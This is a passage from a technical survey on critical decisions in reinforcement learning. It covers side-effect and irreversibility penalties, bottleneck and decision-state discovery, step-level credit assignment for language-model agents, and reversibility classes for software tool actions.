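The records can show that similar patients rarely survived with the treatments they received, but they can't establish that a patient was in a dead-end, because that also depends on what would have happened with treatments that nobody tried. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments. Fatemi and colleagues, who did not test their method at another hospital, warn against using the flags alone to deny anyone care. Doctors could still use the flags to choose cases for review.

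### Irreversibility as a measure of side effects

A reward function usually covers only a small part of what people care about. A robot rewarded for crossing a room loses no reward if it breaks a vase on the way. Penalizing irreversible actions can prevent such damage, as the Turf experiment showed. However, a penalty based only on whether the agent can return to its starting state is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

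Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed measuring how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Here sₜ is the current state, s′ₜ is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and |S| is the number of states. In the simplest version, R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it can't, so d is the share of all states that the agent could reach from s′ₜ but can't reach from sₜ. The agent's reward falls by β times d, where β is a weight the designer chooses.

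In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way. Either push made the starting position unreachable, but pushing the box into a corner put more states out of reach than pushing it aside. An agent penalized only for losing the starting position took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner. An agent penalized by relative reachability pushed the box aside.

The measure still does not increase in proportion to the damage. If every vase can be either intact or broken, breaking one puts half of all combinations out of reach, and breaking another puts half of the rest out of reach. The total penalty is β/2 for one vase, 3β/4 for two and almost β for a hundred, so after the first few, breaking another vase adds almost nothing to the penalty.

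The main objection is that some tasks require irreversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of breaking eggs to make an omelette. If each exit in the one-way-door task counts as leading to its own final state, there are six states in all. The best action, leaving by the left exit, makes five of them unreachable, while the worst, going through the door, makes only three unreachable. The best action therefore gets the larger penalty. If β is above 12, the agent does better by moving between the corridor and the junction forever than by taking the left exit.

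Krakovna and colleagues use a weight, β, to distinguish breaking eggs for an omelette from breaking a vase. The omelette earns a large reward, while a shortcut through the vase saves only a little time, so a suitable β lets the agent break the eggs but not the vase. But they chose β for each test using a hidden score that measured what the designer really wanted. The results show that a suitable β exists, but not that a designer could find it without already knowing which side effects are bad.

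In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) rewarded an agent for remaining able to complete other tasks later. They gave this reward the highest weight at which the agent could still complete its current task. This rule needs no hidden score. In a version of Sokoban, the agent had to collect coins that then disappeared, so it could not avoid irreversible changes. In a two-box level, an agent rewarded for being able to return to the starting state lost that reward whatever it did, and got both boxes stuck. An agent rewarded for remaining able to complete future tasks got neither stuck. In a three-box level, calculating the future-task reward exactly needed too much memory, and an agent using an approximation got about one box stuck per episode.

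These measures weight every state or future task equally, although people care far more about some than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning the weights from human feedback. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) penalizes changes in the agent's ability to pursue a chosen set of other rewards, and loosely interprets the penalty's weight as the designer's doubt about the main reward. *Low impact agency* (2023) treats this penalty and relative reachability as versions of one general measure.

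If the penalty is there because the agent is unsure about the reward, the agent could also try asking. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, object that the usual methods penalize a whole plan if any part of it has a large impact. They would rather apply the penalty only as the agent chooses each action, so that it can start the plan but pause to learn more about what people want before giving up a valuable option. A kitchen robot could then take out the pan and the eggs, and ask before breaking the eggs.

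## What do critical decisions show about the structure of a task?

Beyond listing important decisions, researchers look for three kinds of structure that show how the decisions fit together. An irreversible action separates one stage from the next, a bottleneck such as a doorway connects two regions, and a decision state is a fork where the right action depends on the goal. Researchers use a different signal to find each kind, and these signals often pick out different places in the same task.

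### Stages

Suppose we group two states together whenever the agent can get from each to the other. In a task without chance, every reversible action then stays within a group, and every irreversible action leads to a different one. The agent can never return to a group it has left, because if it could, all the states along the way would belong to that group. The irreversible actions therefore put the groups in order, like the stages of a process. In graph theory, these groups are called strongly connected components, and Kazemitabar and Beigy (2009) used them as a basis for learning skills.

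In the one-way-door task, the corridor and the junction form the first stage, because the agent can move freely between them. The back room is a stage of its own. If each exit leads to its own final state, those three final states are stages too. The four irreversible actions are the only links between stages. The stages are only partially ordered. For example, the back room comes neither before nor after the final state of the left exit, because no episode includes both.

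A task can have a huge number of stages. In the vase task, breaking a vase starts a new stage. With 100 vases, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of surviving vases, each a different stage, though an agent passes through at most 101 stages.

The grouping is less clear when chance affects whether the agent reaches a state. Suppose an agent can get between A and B, and between B and C, 90% of the time in either direction, but between A and C only 81% of the time. If two states belong together when the agent can get between them at least 85% of the time, B belongs with both A and C, but A and C do not belong with each other.

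Errors in estimating reversibility also affect whole groups. The recordings of the agent that only walks forward would put the corridor and the junction in separate stages. If a network wrongly judged the one-way door to be reversible, the back room would merge with the first stage, erasing the most important division in the task.

A graded measure avoids some of these problems. *A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2021) treats the lowest cost of getting from one state to another as a distance, which can differ by direction. For the Sokoban push that takes 17 moves to undo, the distance is one step forward and 17 back, although the states before and after it belong to the same stage. A one-way door would make the distance back infinite, but the paper rules this out by assuming that the agent can always reach its goal.

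### Bottlenecks

Many tasks have important divisions that the agent can cross in both directions. For example, two rooms of three by three cells might be joined by a single doorway cell. Every move is reversible, so the whole task is one stage, yet the agent can only change rooms through the doorway. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of methods for learning at several levels of detail, describes bottlenecks as small regions that an agent must pass through to reach a larger one. Its other example is a key that opens the way to new levels of a video game.

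McGovern and Barto (2001) looked for states that are common in successful episodes and rare in unsuccessful ones. Their diverse density score multiplies together the probabilities that a state occurs in each successful episode and that it does not occur in each unsuccessful one. If the goal is in the second room, every successful episode includes the doorway. But an agent that goes through the doorway and then fails to find the goal lowers the doorway's score. The method also needs an agent that already succeeds some of the time. Stolle and Precup (2002) instead looked for states that an agent visits repeatedly while solving many different tasks.

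Other methods draw the task as a graph, with a point for each state and a link for each possible move. The Q-Cut algorithm (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) looks for the weakest place to cut the graph between the start and the goal. In the two-room task, cutting at the doorway removes one link toward the goal. Cutting off the corner where the agent starts removes two, and splitting a room down the middle removes three. Q-Cut therefore cuts at the doorway. It needs a graph of the entire task, whereas a later version, L-Cut, builds a smaller graph from each episode.

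Şimşek and Barto (2008) used betweenness, which measures how often a state lies on the shortest routes between other states:

b(v) = Σ w(s,t) × σ(s,t,v) / σ(s,t)

The sum covers every pair of a starting state s and a destination t other than v. σ(s,t) is the number of shortest routes from s to t, σ(s,t,v) is the number of those that pass through v, and w(s,t) is a weight. With all weights set to 1, the doorway scores 9 × 9 × 2 = 162, because it lies on every route between the nine cells of one room and the nine of the other, in both directions. A corner far from the doorway scores 2.7.

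The cells on either side of the doorway score 170, slightly more than the doorway, because they also lie on some routes within their own rooms. Betweenness therefore identifies the passage but doesn't single out the doorway cell. Şimşek and Barto set each weight to the reward the agent expects to collect on the way from s to t, so their version also depends on the reward.

### From bottleneck to subgoal

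Once a program has found a bottleneck, it can teach the agent to go there as a skill in its own right. Klissarov and colleagues give a general procedure:

1. Collect transitions from the agent's experience and identify the bottlenecks.
2. For each bottleneck, create a separate reward of 1 for reaching it, and train a policy to earn that reward.
3. Add this policy to the agent's choices as an option, a course of action that can begin anywhere and ends at the bottleneck.
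4. Train a higher-level policy to choose among the options.

An agent that can reliably reach the doorway explores the second room more easily, and it can reuse the skill wherever the goal is in that room. A good subgoal also makes learning easier because it splits the task into shorter subtasks, which makes the differences between action values large enough to learn from. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 that is 50 steps away, taking a step in the wrong direction and then stepping back lowers the discounted return by only about 0.001. If the subgoal is five steps away and has its own reward of 1, the same mistake lowers it by about 0.11.

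However, badly chosen subgoals can slow learning. Klissarov and colleagues write that researchers do not generally understand how aiming for bottlenecks improves reward. Most of the methods also need an explicit graph, which is impractical for large or continuous tasks. Spectral methods avoid the need for a graph by training a neural network to give similar numbers to states that occur close together in time. In a two-room task, one such set of numbers changes little within each room and more sharply at the doorway.

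*Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations* (Mesbah, Hosseini et al., 2024) finds doorways without a graph. The agent learns action values for each cell and also averages them over the cell and its neighbors. The averages are useful in the middle of a room, where neighboring cells usually have the same best action. Next to a doorway, the agent should move down from the cell above the opening and up from the cell below it, so the average favors neither direction.

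At each step, the program calculates free energy, a measure of uncertainty, for both sets of values and selects the set with the lower free energy. It counts how often this selection changes as the agent enters each state, and marks the states with the highest counts as bottlenecks. In a two-room maze where a third of the agent's moves failed, it found the doorway by the 40th episode. It also found bottlenecks in mazes of two, three and four rooms when half of the moves failed, but in a nine-room maze it found only some of the doorways.

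Mesbah and colleagues compared their method with counting visits, but not with the graph methods they expected to struggle when moves often fail. They also did not test whether the bottlenecks helped an agent learn. Their method requires the start and goal to be in different rooms, and by the 50th episode in the two-room maze it had also marked other states on the best route to the goal. The states it marks therefore depend on the agent's current goal as well as the layout of the maze.

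Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately make subgoals depend on the agent. They divide the states into regions and count how many of the policy's most likely routes out of a region pass through each state. In a four-room maze, the regions matched the rooms and the highest-scoring states were the doors, and the door to the room with the goal took priority. A policy that took a different route could produce different subgoals in the same maze.

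### Decision states

A bottleneck is a place the agent has to pass through, but it may have nothing to decide there. van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, asked instead how much an agent needs to know about its goal in each state. They measured this with mutual information:

I(G;A|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|s,G)

Here G is the goal, and H is the entropy of the agent's action, measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. At the junction of a T-shaped maze, someone who does not know the goal cannot predict whether the agent will turn left or right, so the entropy is one bit. Once they know the goal, the entropy is zero. The agent therefore needs one bit of goal information at the junction and none in the corridor leading to it.

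An agent can also use goal information it does not need. In the back room of the one-way-door task, it could choose between the two equally good exits based on its goal. Its action would then contain one bit of information about the goal without affecting the reward. To exclude such cases, van Dijk and colleagues look for a policy that uses as little goal information as possible for a given level of reward.

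In a test maze of six rooms where any cell could be the goal, doorways often required less goal information than the cells around them, because only two moves are useful in a doorway. The amount required peaked in front of the doorways, sometimes several cells away, where the routes to different doorways crossed and the agent had to commit to one of the rooms.

The kind of information the agent needs also changes along the way. Before entering a room, it needs to know whether the goal is inside, and after entering, where. To find these changes, van Dijk and colleagues calculated how much of the goal information needed in a state had not affected earlier actions. This new information was greatest at doorways and corners. They define a subgoal as the point where a new part of the goal begins to guide the agent's actions. In *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011), van Dijk and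 Polani used such points to build options automatically.

An agent needs little information about its goal at any one time. In *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, van Dijk (2013) calculated that specifying the goal in a larger maze took 9.4 bits, but choosing the best action took only 1.06 bits on average, where the maximum for four possible moves is two bits.

The same quantity measures how much an observer learns about the goal by watching the action. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that different goals can lead to the same behavior, in which case the observer cannot tell them apart.

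### InfoBot

Goyal and colleagues turned this idea into a training method for neural networks, called InfoBot. It subtracts a charge from the agent's reward for using information about the goal:

J = E[reward] − β I(A;G|S)

The weight β sets the size of the charge. To calculate it for a single step, suppose that someone knows the agent's policy but not its goal. Their best prediction of its action is the default policy, the average of its policies for the different goals:

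π₀(a|s) = Σ p(g) π(a|s,g)

Here p(g) is the probability of goal g, and the sum covers all goals. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and the default policy. This divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero if they are the same.

In the one-way-door task with swapped payoffs, the agent acts the same way in the corridor for both goals, so it incurs no penalty there. At the junction, the default policy chooses the left exit and the door with equal probability, and the agent incurs a penalty of β for one bit.

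Using the goal at the junction raises the average value from 7 to 9.5, so using the full bit of information about the goal is better than ignoring the goal if the penalty for that bit is less than 2.5. The agent can also compromise by following the goal most of the time. In the back room, it has no reason to use any information about the goal.

In large tasks, the default policy is hard to calculate. InfoBot therefore compresses the state and the goal into a short code, chooses the action based on the state and that code, and penalizes the goal information in the code. The code may contain goal information that does not affect the action, so a high penalty can exaggerate how much the decision depends on the goal.

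Penalizing agents for using information about their goal helped them navigate larger mazes than those they had trained in. In one task, an agent had to find an object in one of several connected rooms. After training in small rooms, InfoBot, which used this penalty, succeeded 81% of the time in medium rooms and 61% in large ones. The same network trained without the penalty succeeded 44% and 24% of the time, so the improvement did not come from the network's design. InfoBot had learned to stay near the center of each room and head straight from doorway to doorway, which works for many goals.

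Goyal and colleagues then used decision states to guide exploration. They kept the part of the network that measures goal information and gave a new agent a bonus for visiting states where this measure was high. The bonus shrank with repeated visits. In mazes of three small rooms, this agent reached the goal 90% of the time, compared with 95% for both agents rewarded for curiosity and agents rewarded for visiting unfamiliar states. In mazes of five rooms, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 54% for the curiosity agents and 0% for the agents rewarded for visiting unfamiliar states.

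### Decision states without given goals

InfoBot needs a set of goals and a reward for reaching them. In *IR-VIC* (Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2019), the agent learns its own goals. At the start of each episode, it receives a random option number. It earns a reward if another network can infer the number from where the agent ends up, so it learns to go to a different place for each number. As in InfoBot, a penalty discourages the agent from using the number more than necessary. The states where it still uses the number serve as subgoals.

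Modhe and colleagues then repeated the exploration test with their own version of InfoBot. The table shows how often agents reached the goal with different exploration bonuses:

| Bonus for visiting | Three small rooms | Five small rooms | Six large rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar states | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.8% |
| Unfamiliar states, with extra for corners and doorways | Not tested | Not tested | 85.9% |
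| States scored by an untrained network | 99.9% | 98.8% | 79.5% |
| InfoBot's decision states | 99.9% | 79.1% | 90.9% |
| IR-VIC's subgoals | 99.3% | 99.4% | 92.9% |

In the small rooms, rewarding unfamiliar states worked at least as well as IR-VIC, although the same kind of bonus had failed completely with five rooms in Goyal and colleagues' experiment. Modhe and colleagues trained all their agents for about ten times as many steps, so the bonus may only have needed more training. In the six large rooms, IR-VIC beat the bonus by about six percentage points. IR-VIC's two-point lead over InfoBot is too small to distinguish from chance variation.

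The bonus for corners and doorways did not help, which suggests that information-based subgoals are more useful than a list of landmarks. But IR-VIC depended on a well-chosen penalty for using the option number. If the penalty was very large, the agent learned no options, and if it was very small, the agent used the option number where it did not need to. Modhe and colleagues chose the penalty by testing different values on a separate set of mazes.

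### Where the signals disagree

In the T-shaped maze, only the junction is a decision state, but Goyal and colleagues point out that every state is a bottleneck under the usual definitions. Knowing that a state is a bottleneck therefore does not help choose a subgoal in this maze.

The one-way-door task separates the signals further. In the table, the stakes are best minus worst, and betweenness includes each exit's final state. The goal information is for the version with swapped payoffs.

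| State | Stakes | Irreversible actions | Betweenness | Goal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Junction | 6.4 | 2 | 4 | 1 bit |
| Back room | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 bits |

The junction and the back room have the same betweenness and the same number of irreversible actions, but the choice in the back room affects neither the reward nor which goal the agent achieves. Someone looking only at how the states are connected would have no reason to consider one choice more critical than the other.

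An ordinary doorway can also have a low value spread. In the two-room task, an agent that turns back at the doorway loses two steps, just as it would after a wrong move in the middle of a room. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is only about 2% of the state's value. The edge of a cliff has a high value spread because one wrong step can be disastrous, but few routes need to pass along it, and the agent may have no reason to go there. The gap in Karino and colleagues' maze was a bottleneck with a high value spread because it was a doorway with cliffs on either side. Without the penalty for falling, it would still have been a bottleneck, but its value spread would have been much smaller.

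### Environment, reward and agent

Stages and bottlenecks are properties of the environment, given a description of its states and the available actions, so they stay the same when only the reward changes. For example, lowering the reward at one exit of the back room would raise the stakes there but would not change the stages or the unweighted betweenness scores. A bottleneck can therefore remain useful when the goal moves. Diverse density and reward-weighted betweenness are partial exceptions, because they use success or reward to find bottlenecks.

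Value spread depends on the reward and the agent, while decision states depend on the set of possible goals. If an agent started halfway along the stem of the T-shaped maze and the goal could also be at the foot of the stem, the starting point would become a decision state too. In IR-VIC, the agent produces the goals, so another agent could identify different decision states in the same maze. Modhe and colleagues also point out that information-based subgoals depend on what the agent can observe, while bottlenecks depend on how the states are connected.

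The best route can depend on the agent. Archer and colleagues penalize an agent for processing information as well as for moving, and find that it may then prefer a longer route that requires less attention. Two agents with the same goal in the same maze could therefore pass through different forks.

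## Which steps matter when the agent is a language model?

The agents in mazes and video games choose from a short list of actions, while an agent built on a language model writes its actions as text. To answer a question, it may write a search query, read the results, open a page, take notes and search again. Its state is all the text it has seen and written so far. Nobody can list every action open to it, and its developers usually have no estimate of Q for any of them.

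The question of which decisions matter came back because of how these agents learn. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same question several times. Each attempt then receives a credit

A = (R − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here R is the reward for that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. Training makes everything the agent wrote in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose two of four attempts succeed and get a reward of 1, and the other two fail and get 0. Every step of the successful attempts gets a credit of 1, and every step of the failed ones gets −1. If a failed attempt began with an excellent search and went wrong only when the agent misread a page, training discourages the search as much as the misreading.

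### Resampling one step

Shen and colleagues tested whether the steps of a search agent really contribute equally. They define the criticality of a state as the standard deviation of the final reward when only the action in that state varies:

C(s) = std of R(s,a), with a drawn from π(a|s)

R(s,a) is the reward the agent gets if it takes action a in state s and from then on always writes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word).

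The agent passed through 294 states while working on 70 questions. In over half the states, resampling the action had almost no effect on the reward. In about 10%, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. If an answer scores either 0 or 1, the maximum standard deviation is 0.5, and a value above 0.4 means that success and failure each occur more than 20% of the time. Choosing search terms or a page to open tended to matter more than reading and answering, and early steps tended to matter more than late ones. But neither the type of step nor its position was enough to identify the critical steps.

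This measure uses only actions the agent might take, whereas true criticality uses random actions. If an agent always turns right at the junction in the one-way-door task, the junction would have a criticality of zero, even though turning right is a serious mistake. This is reasonable for training, because GRPO can't learn from an alternative the agent never tries, but it would make the measure a poor guide to where the agent needs supervision.

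Always writing the most probable token can also make a state look more critical than it is. Suppose two search queries each lead to a correct answer half the time when the later steps vary. With the later steps fixed, each query has only one outcome. If one succeeds and the other fails, the state looks highly critical, although the queries are equally good.

### Training on the critical steps

Measuring criticality this way for every state would be too slow during training, so CARL, the method that Shen and colleagues built on this result, uses the entropy of the agent's actions instead. The idea is that an agent facing an important choice will often see several plausible options. The program samples several actions in a state and averages −log π per token, so that long actions don't get a high score merely for being long. Training on a question then works as follows:

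1. The agent makes one or more complete attempts at the question.
2. The program goes back to the state with the fewest actions tried relative to its entropy, and the agent continues from there with a new action. This repeats until there are 16 endings.
3. The program estimates the value of each state by averaging the values of the states that followed it. The credit for an action is the value of the state it led to minus the value of the state before it.
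4. The agent learns only from states in which it tried more than one action.

Suppose the agent tries two searches in the same state, and their estimated values are 0.75 and 0.25. The state has a value of 0.5, so the searches get credits of 0.25 and −0.25. The steps they have in common get none of this credit.

With a model of 4 billion parameters and up to 32 steps per attempt, CARL answered 61.9% of questions correctly, as judged by another language model, compared with 59.7% for GRPO. It learned from 32 actions per question, 72% fewer than GRPO's 115. But collecting the attempts took 141 actions per question, compared with 115 for GRPO, so CARL saved work only in the updates. A version that began with one complete attempt instead of eight roughly halved the work of collection in a test with at most ten steps, but was no more accurate than GRPO. With a model of 3 billion parameters, which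 tended to make short attempts, CARL saved almost nothing.

Removing parts of the method shows where the gain came from. These results are for the same 4-billion-parameter model with at most ten steps:

| Training method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.5% |
| CARL | 60.5% |
| CARL, branching from random states | 58.1% |
| CARL, learning from all actions | 59.4% |
| CARL, with each ending's reward as the credit | 55.0% |

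Removing any one of CARL's three parts left it no better than GRPO. Giving each action its own credit mattered most, and leaving out the unimportant actions added only about one point. Finding the critical steps therefore seems to help mainly when the method can also identify which actions were good at those steps.

### Why routine steps slow learning

In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) worked out how much of a burden unimportant steps should be. They call a state routine if the distribution of the final return is the same for every action the agent might take there, and critical otherwise. For example, a coding agent that has decided to look at some test failures can run all the tests, run only the failing one or open a saved log, and its chance of fixing the bug is nearly the same in each case. Choosing which file to change, by contrast, is a critical step.

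The decision density, ρ, is the average number of critical steps in an episode divided by the total number of steps. On a routine step, an action's credit under GRPO doesn't depend on the action, because the agent would have done equally well with another. The updates for such steps cancel out over many episodes, but in any one batch they cancel only partly and leave noise. The noise from T steps grows roughly as √T, while the useful signal from a fixed number of critical steps stays the same.

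A method that gives each step its own credit, Q(s,a) − V(s), avoids the noise from routine steps because their credit is zero. Its signal-to-noise ratio should therefore exceed GRPO's by a factor proportional to 1/√ρ, where ρ is the fraction of steps that are critical. This advantage should be about five times as large on a task where one step in 25 matters as on a task where every step does. By this account, a long task is not a problem in itself, because a task with 100 critical steps and no routine ones would add no routine noise to GRPO's training signal.

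Pernot and Retault tested the prediction in a small artificial task where the agent has to choose the right door several times, with a varying number of meaningless choices in between. The step-by-step method's signal-to-noise ratio was 2.3 times GRPO's when every step was critical and 17.4 times GRPO's when one step in 51 was, which is close to the predicted growth. Learning speed differed much less, as the methods learned equally fast when every step was critical and GRPO needed about twice as many training steps when one in 51 was.

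The first of those results used exact values, which no real agent has. If the value estimates contain random errors, the advantage is proportional to 1/√(ρ + σ²), where σ² measures the noise from those errors. Once σ² is larger than ρ, making the critical steps rarer hardly increases the advantage. Pernot and Retault did not test real language-model agents. Exactly routine states are probably very rare for such agents, because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, including a command that deletes the whole project.

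### Separating a step's effect from later luck

A step can lead to both good and bad outcomes without being critical, because later events may cause the difference. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, encountered this problem with an agent that had to decline a request until the tool it needed became available. In one group of attempts, the agent declined correctly every time, yet the reward varied between 0 and 1. Selecting steps by mixed rewards alone would have included this response in training, even though there was no difference in behavior to learn from.

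They therefore measure importance much as Karino and colleagues did, by the variance in average reward across actions. The program has no value estimates from which to calculate this variance, so it samples several actions in the same state and then several continuations of each action. For a state with four equally likely actions, the variance is 0.25 if two always succeed and two always fail, but zero if all four succeed half the time. The overall success rate is 50% in both cases, so a single outcome per action isn't enough to distinguish them.

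Chen and colleagues train on a step only if two more conditions hold. The training reward must capture how the action affects success in the whole task, and some available action must be better than what the model already does on average.

They tested this on two kinds of tool-use task with Gemma 4, an open model from Google. In one, a tool the agent needs is missing until the next turn. In the other, the user leaves out a piece of information and supplies it a turn later. For each task, Chen and colleagues trained the response before the missing item arrived and the response after it separately:

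| What was missing | Response trained | Variance due to the action | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Before it arrives | 0.010 | 14% | 9.5% |
| Tool | After it arrives | 0.027 | 14% | 28.3% |
| Information | Before it arrives | 0.036 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Information | After it arrives | 0.000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

In both tasks, training helped more at the response with the higher variance. Always training the earlier response, or always the later one, would have been the worse choice in one of the two tasks. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two choices, each between two responses. For the missing information, the two trained versions differ by fewer than six of the 200 test tasks.

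Variance can't be the whole explanation either. When the tool was missing, the earlier response had some variance, but training it lowered accuracy. The model already avoided premature changes about 97% of the time in that case, so it had little room to improve.

Chen and colleagues also tried limiting the updates to particular responses while keeping a single credit for the whole episode. Accuracy on the missing-information task stayed close to its starting level, whichever responses they chose. As with CARL, choosing which steps to train on helped little without a reward specific to each step.

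### Credit from a model looking back

Sampling many continuations is expensive, and a language model may already know enough about a task to judge a step after seeing how one episode ended. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this idea in a method called RICL:

1. The agent completes an episode.
2. For each state in it, a second language model sees what happened afterwards and writes a short piece of advice for that state.
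3. The program adds the advice to the agent's prompt and compares the probability of each action with and without it.
4. An action that becomes more likely gets positive credit, and one that becomes less likely gets negative credit.

An action's credit is β × log(π′(a|s) / π₀(a|s)), plus a correction that is the same for every action in the state. π₀ is the agent's policy without the advice, π′ is its policy with the advice, and β sets the scale. If the advice doubles the probability of moving left, that action's credit is 0.69β before the correction.

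The main test used a corridor of ten cells, in which the agent has to fetch a key from the left end and then take it to a locked door at the right end. With about ten sampled episodes, RICL estimated the credits as accurately as the standard method of averaging returns did with about 1,000. Part of this advantage must come from the models' training text, since any language model is trained on text in which keys open doors. The advantage might be much smaller in a task that the training text doesn't cover.

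In the same corridor, the researchers measured how far the agent's policy would have to change in each state to become a better one. The largest changes were in the state where the agent picks up the key and in an earlier state where it should have headed toward the key but often did not. RICL found both. When the researchers showed a language model the episodes and asked it to name the critical state, it found only the key pickup. Picking up the key is an obvious turning point in any account of the task, but the earlier state is critical only because of this agent's weakness.

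The RICL paper proves that for any two policies, the change from one to the other reflects the credits under some reward function. This is true even when the advice is bad, so the theorem can't show that the credits fit the real task. In an experiment with handwritten feedback, training still worked when the feedback was right only 70% of the time.

RICL needs fewer training episodes, but it doesn't always take less time. On four small navigation tasks, training with RICL took about one-fiftieth as many environment steps as training a small network from scratch. On the two longer tasks, it still took more than twice as long, even on more powerful hardware.

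### Tokens and sentences

A single step may contain hundreds of tokens, and two lines of work in 2025 looked for the important parts of a model's reasoning. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of the model's prediction at every token while it solved mathematics problems. Most tokens, such as the end of a word or the next symbol in a formula, were almost certain. A minority had high entropy, and many of these were words like "suppose", "however" and "wait", where the reasoning can take a new direction.

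They then trained models only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this worked about as well as training on all tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters, it worked better, and the model scored 11 points higher on a 2025 mathematics competition than it did with ordinary training. Training only on the other 80% of tokens worked much worse.

This shows where training has its effect, which is not quite the same as where the answer is decided. If the model already gives a token a probability of 99.9%, choosing that token produces a very small update, because the probability can hardly rise further. Leaving such tokens out would therefore change training little, even if some of them mattered to the answer.

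In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) directly measured how each sentence in a model's reasoning affects its answer. They cut off the reasoning just before a sentence, had the model continue from there 100 times, and compared the final answers with those it gave when it kept the sentence. They counted only continuations that replaced the original sentence with one of different meaning, since including paraphrases would make an important sentence look unimportant.

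One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero does not count, so the answer is 19. The model was on course to answer 20 until it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal and check. That sentence sharply raised its chance of answering correctly, while the arithmetic that followed mostly carried out the plan. Across the problems, sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to have more effect than sentences in which it calculated something.

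This method measures changes in the answer, not in the reward, so a sentence that moves the model from one wrong answer to another counts as important, although it would make no difference by CARL's measure. The method also takes a lot of compute, since a trace of 150 sentences needs 15,000 continuations.

### Where entropy and effect part ways

Entropy is popular in this work because it takes little compute to calculate, but it measures how undecided the model is, and the model may be undecided between equally good options. The coding agent that could run all the tests or only one has high entropy on a routine step. Among routine steps, those with high entropy also add the most noise under GRPO, because the agent varies its actions there and receives credit for variations that changed nothing.

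A model can also be confidently wrong. If it always misreads a date format in the same way, its entropy at that point is close to zero, and neither CARL nor training on high-entropy tokens would focus on the mistake. Resampling the model's own actions wouldn't reveal it either. Someone would have to supply the alternative, for instance from a stronger model.

In CARL's data, critical states tended to have higher entropy than the others, but the two groups overlapped. The reported Cliff's delta of 0.42 means that if we pick one state from each group at random, the critical one has higher entropy about 71% of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 50% for guessing. CARL can tolerate some unimportant states with high entropy. If it tries several actions in such a state and they all lead to the same result, the actions get no credit, so the agent wastes computation but learns nothing false. A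 critical state with low entropy is a more serious problem, because CARL may never try several actions there.

Averaging entropy over tokens can also hide an important choice. Suppose an agent is undecided between two files to delete, and the file name is the only uncertain token in its five-token command. The average entropy is 0.14. If the agent first writes 95 predictable tokens of explanation as part of the same action, the average falls to 0.007, although the choice is the same.

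Huang and colleagues treated low rather than high entropy as the sign of a critical state. But their agents earned a bonus for varying their actions, which gave them a reason to vary harmless choices. A language model without that bonus lacks this reason. Its entropy mostly reflects what it learned from text and how much training has narrowed its range of outputs, so the same entropy value can't mean the same thing for both kinds of agent.

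### Which software actions can be undone?

A step may be impossible to reverse whether or not it is critical. Estimating reversibility from recorded episodes would require letting the agent make mistakes first. But an agent that works through software uses tools with names and documentation, so people can label each tool as reversible or not in advance.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes by how reversible they are: those that change nothing, those that can be undone exactly, those that are compensable (a further action can make the result acceptable, but with some downside) and those that are permanent. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes, numbered R0 to R4. The extra class covers changes that are hard to recover from because recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and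 colleagues, 2026) turns similar categories into a score between 0 and 1.

| After the action | Example | Four classes | Five classes | POLAR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | Reading a file | Idempotent | R0 | Not scored |
| The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Creating a file | Reversible | R1 | Up to 1 |
| The agent can reach an acceptable state at a cost | Booking a ticket that it can cancel for a fee | Compensable | R2 | Between 0 and 1 |
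| Recovery needs someone else or unlimited effort | Changing access rights | No separate class | R3 | No separate category |
| No recovery is possible | Deleting the only copy of some data | Irreversible | R4 | 0 |

These classes don't measure how much is at stake, since a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

### Why a sent email is permanent

Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into its context, which is the text it works from, and the state of the world. A program can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can restore the world only in part. If an operator restores an agent to a point before it sent an email, the agent has no record of the email, but the recipient still has it. The restored agent might send it again.

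Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

1. Someone has a complete record of the earlier state.
2. The agent has the authority to put that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

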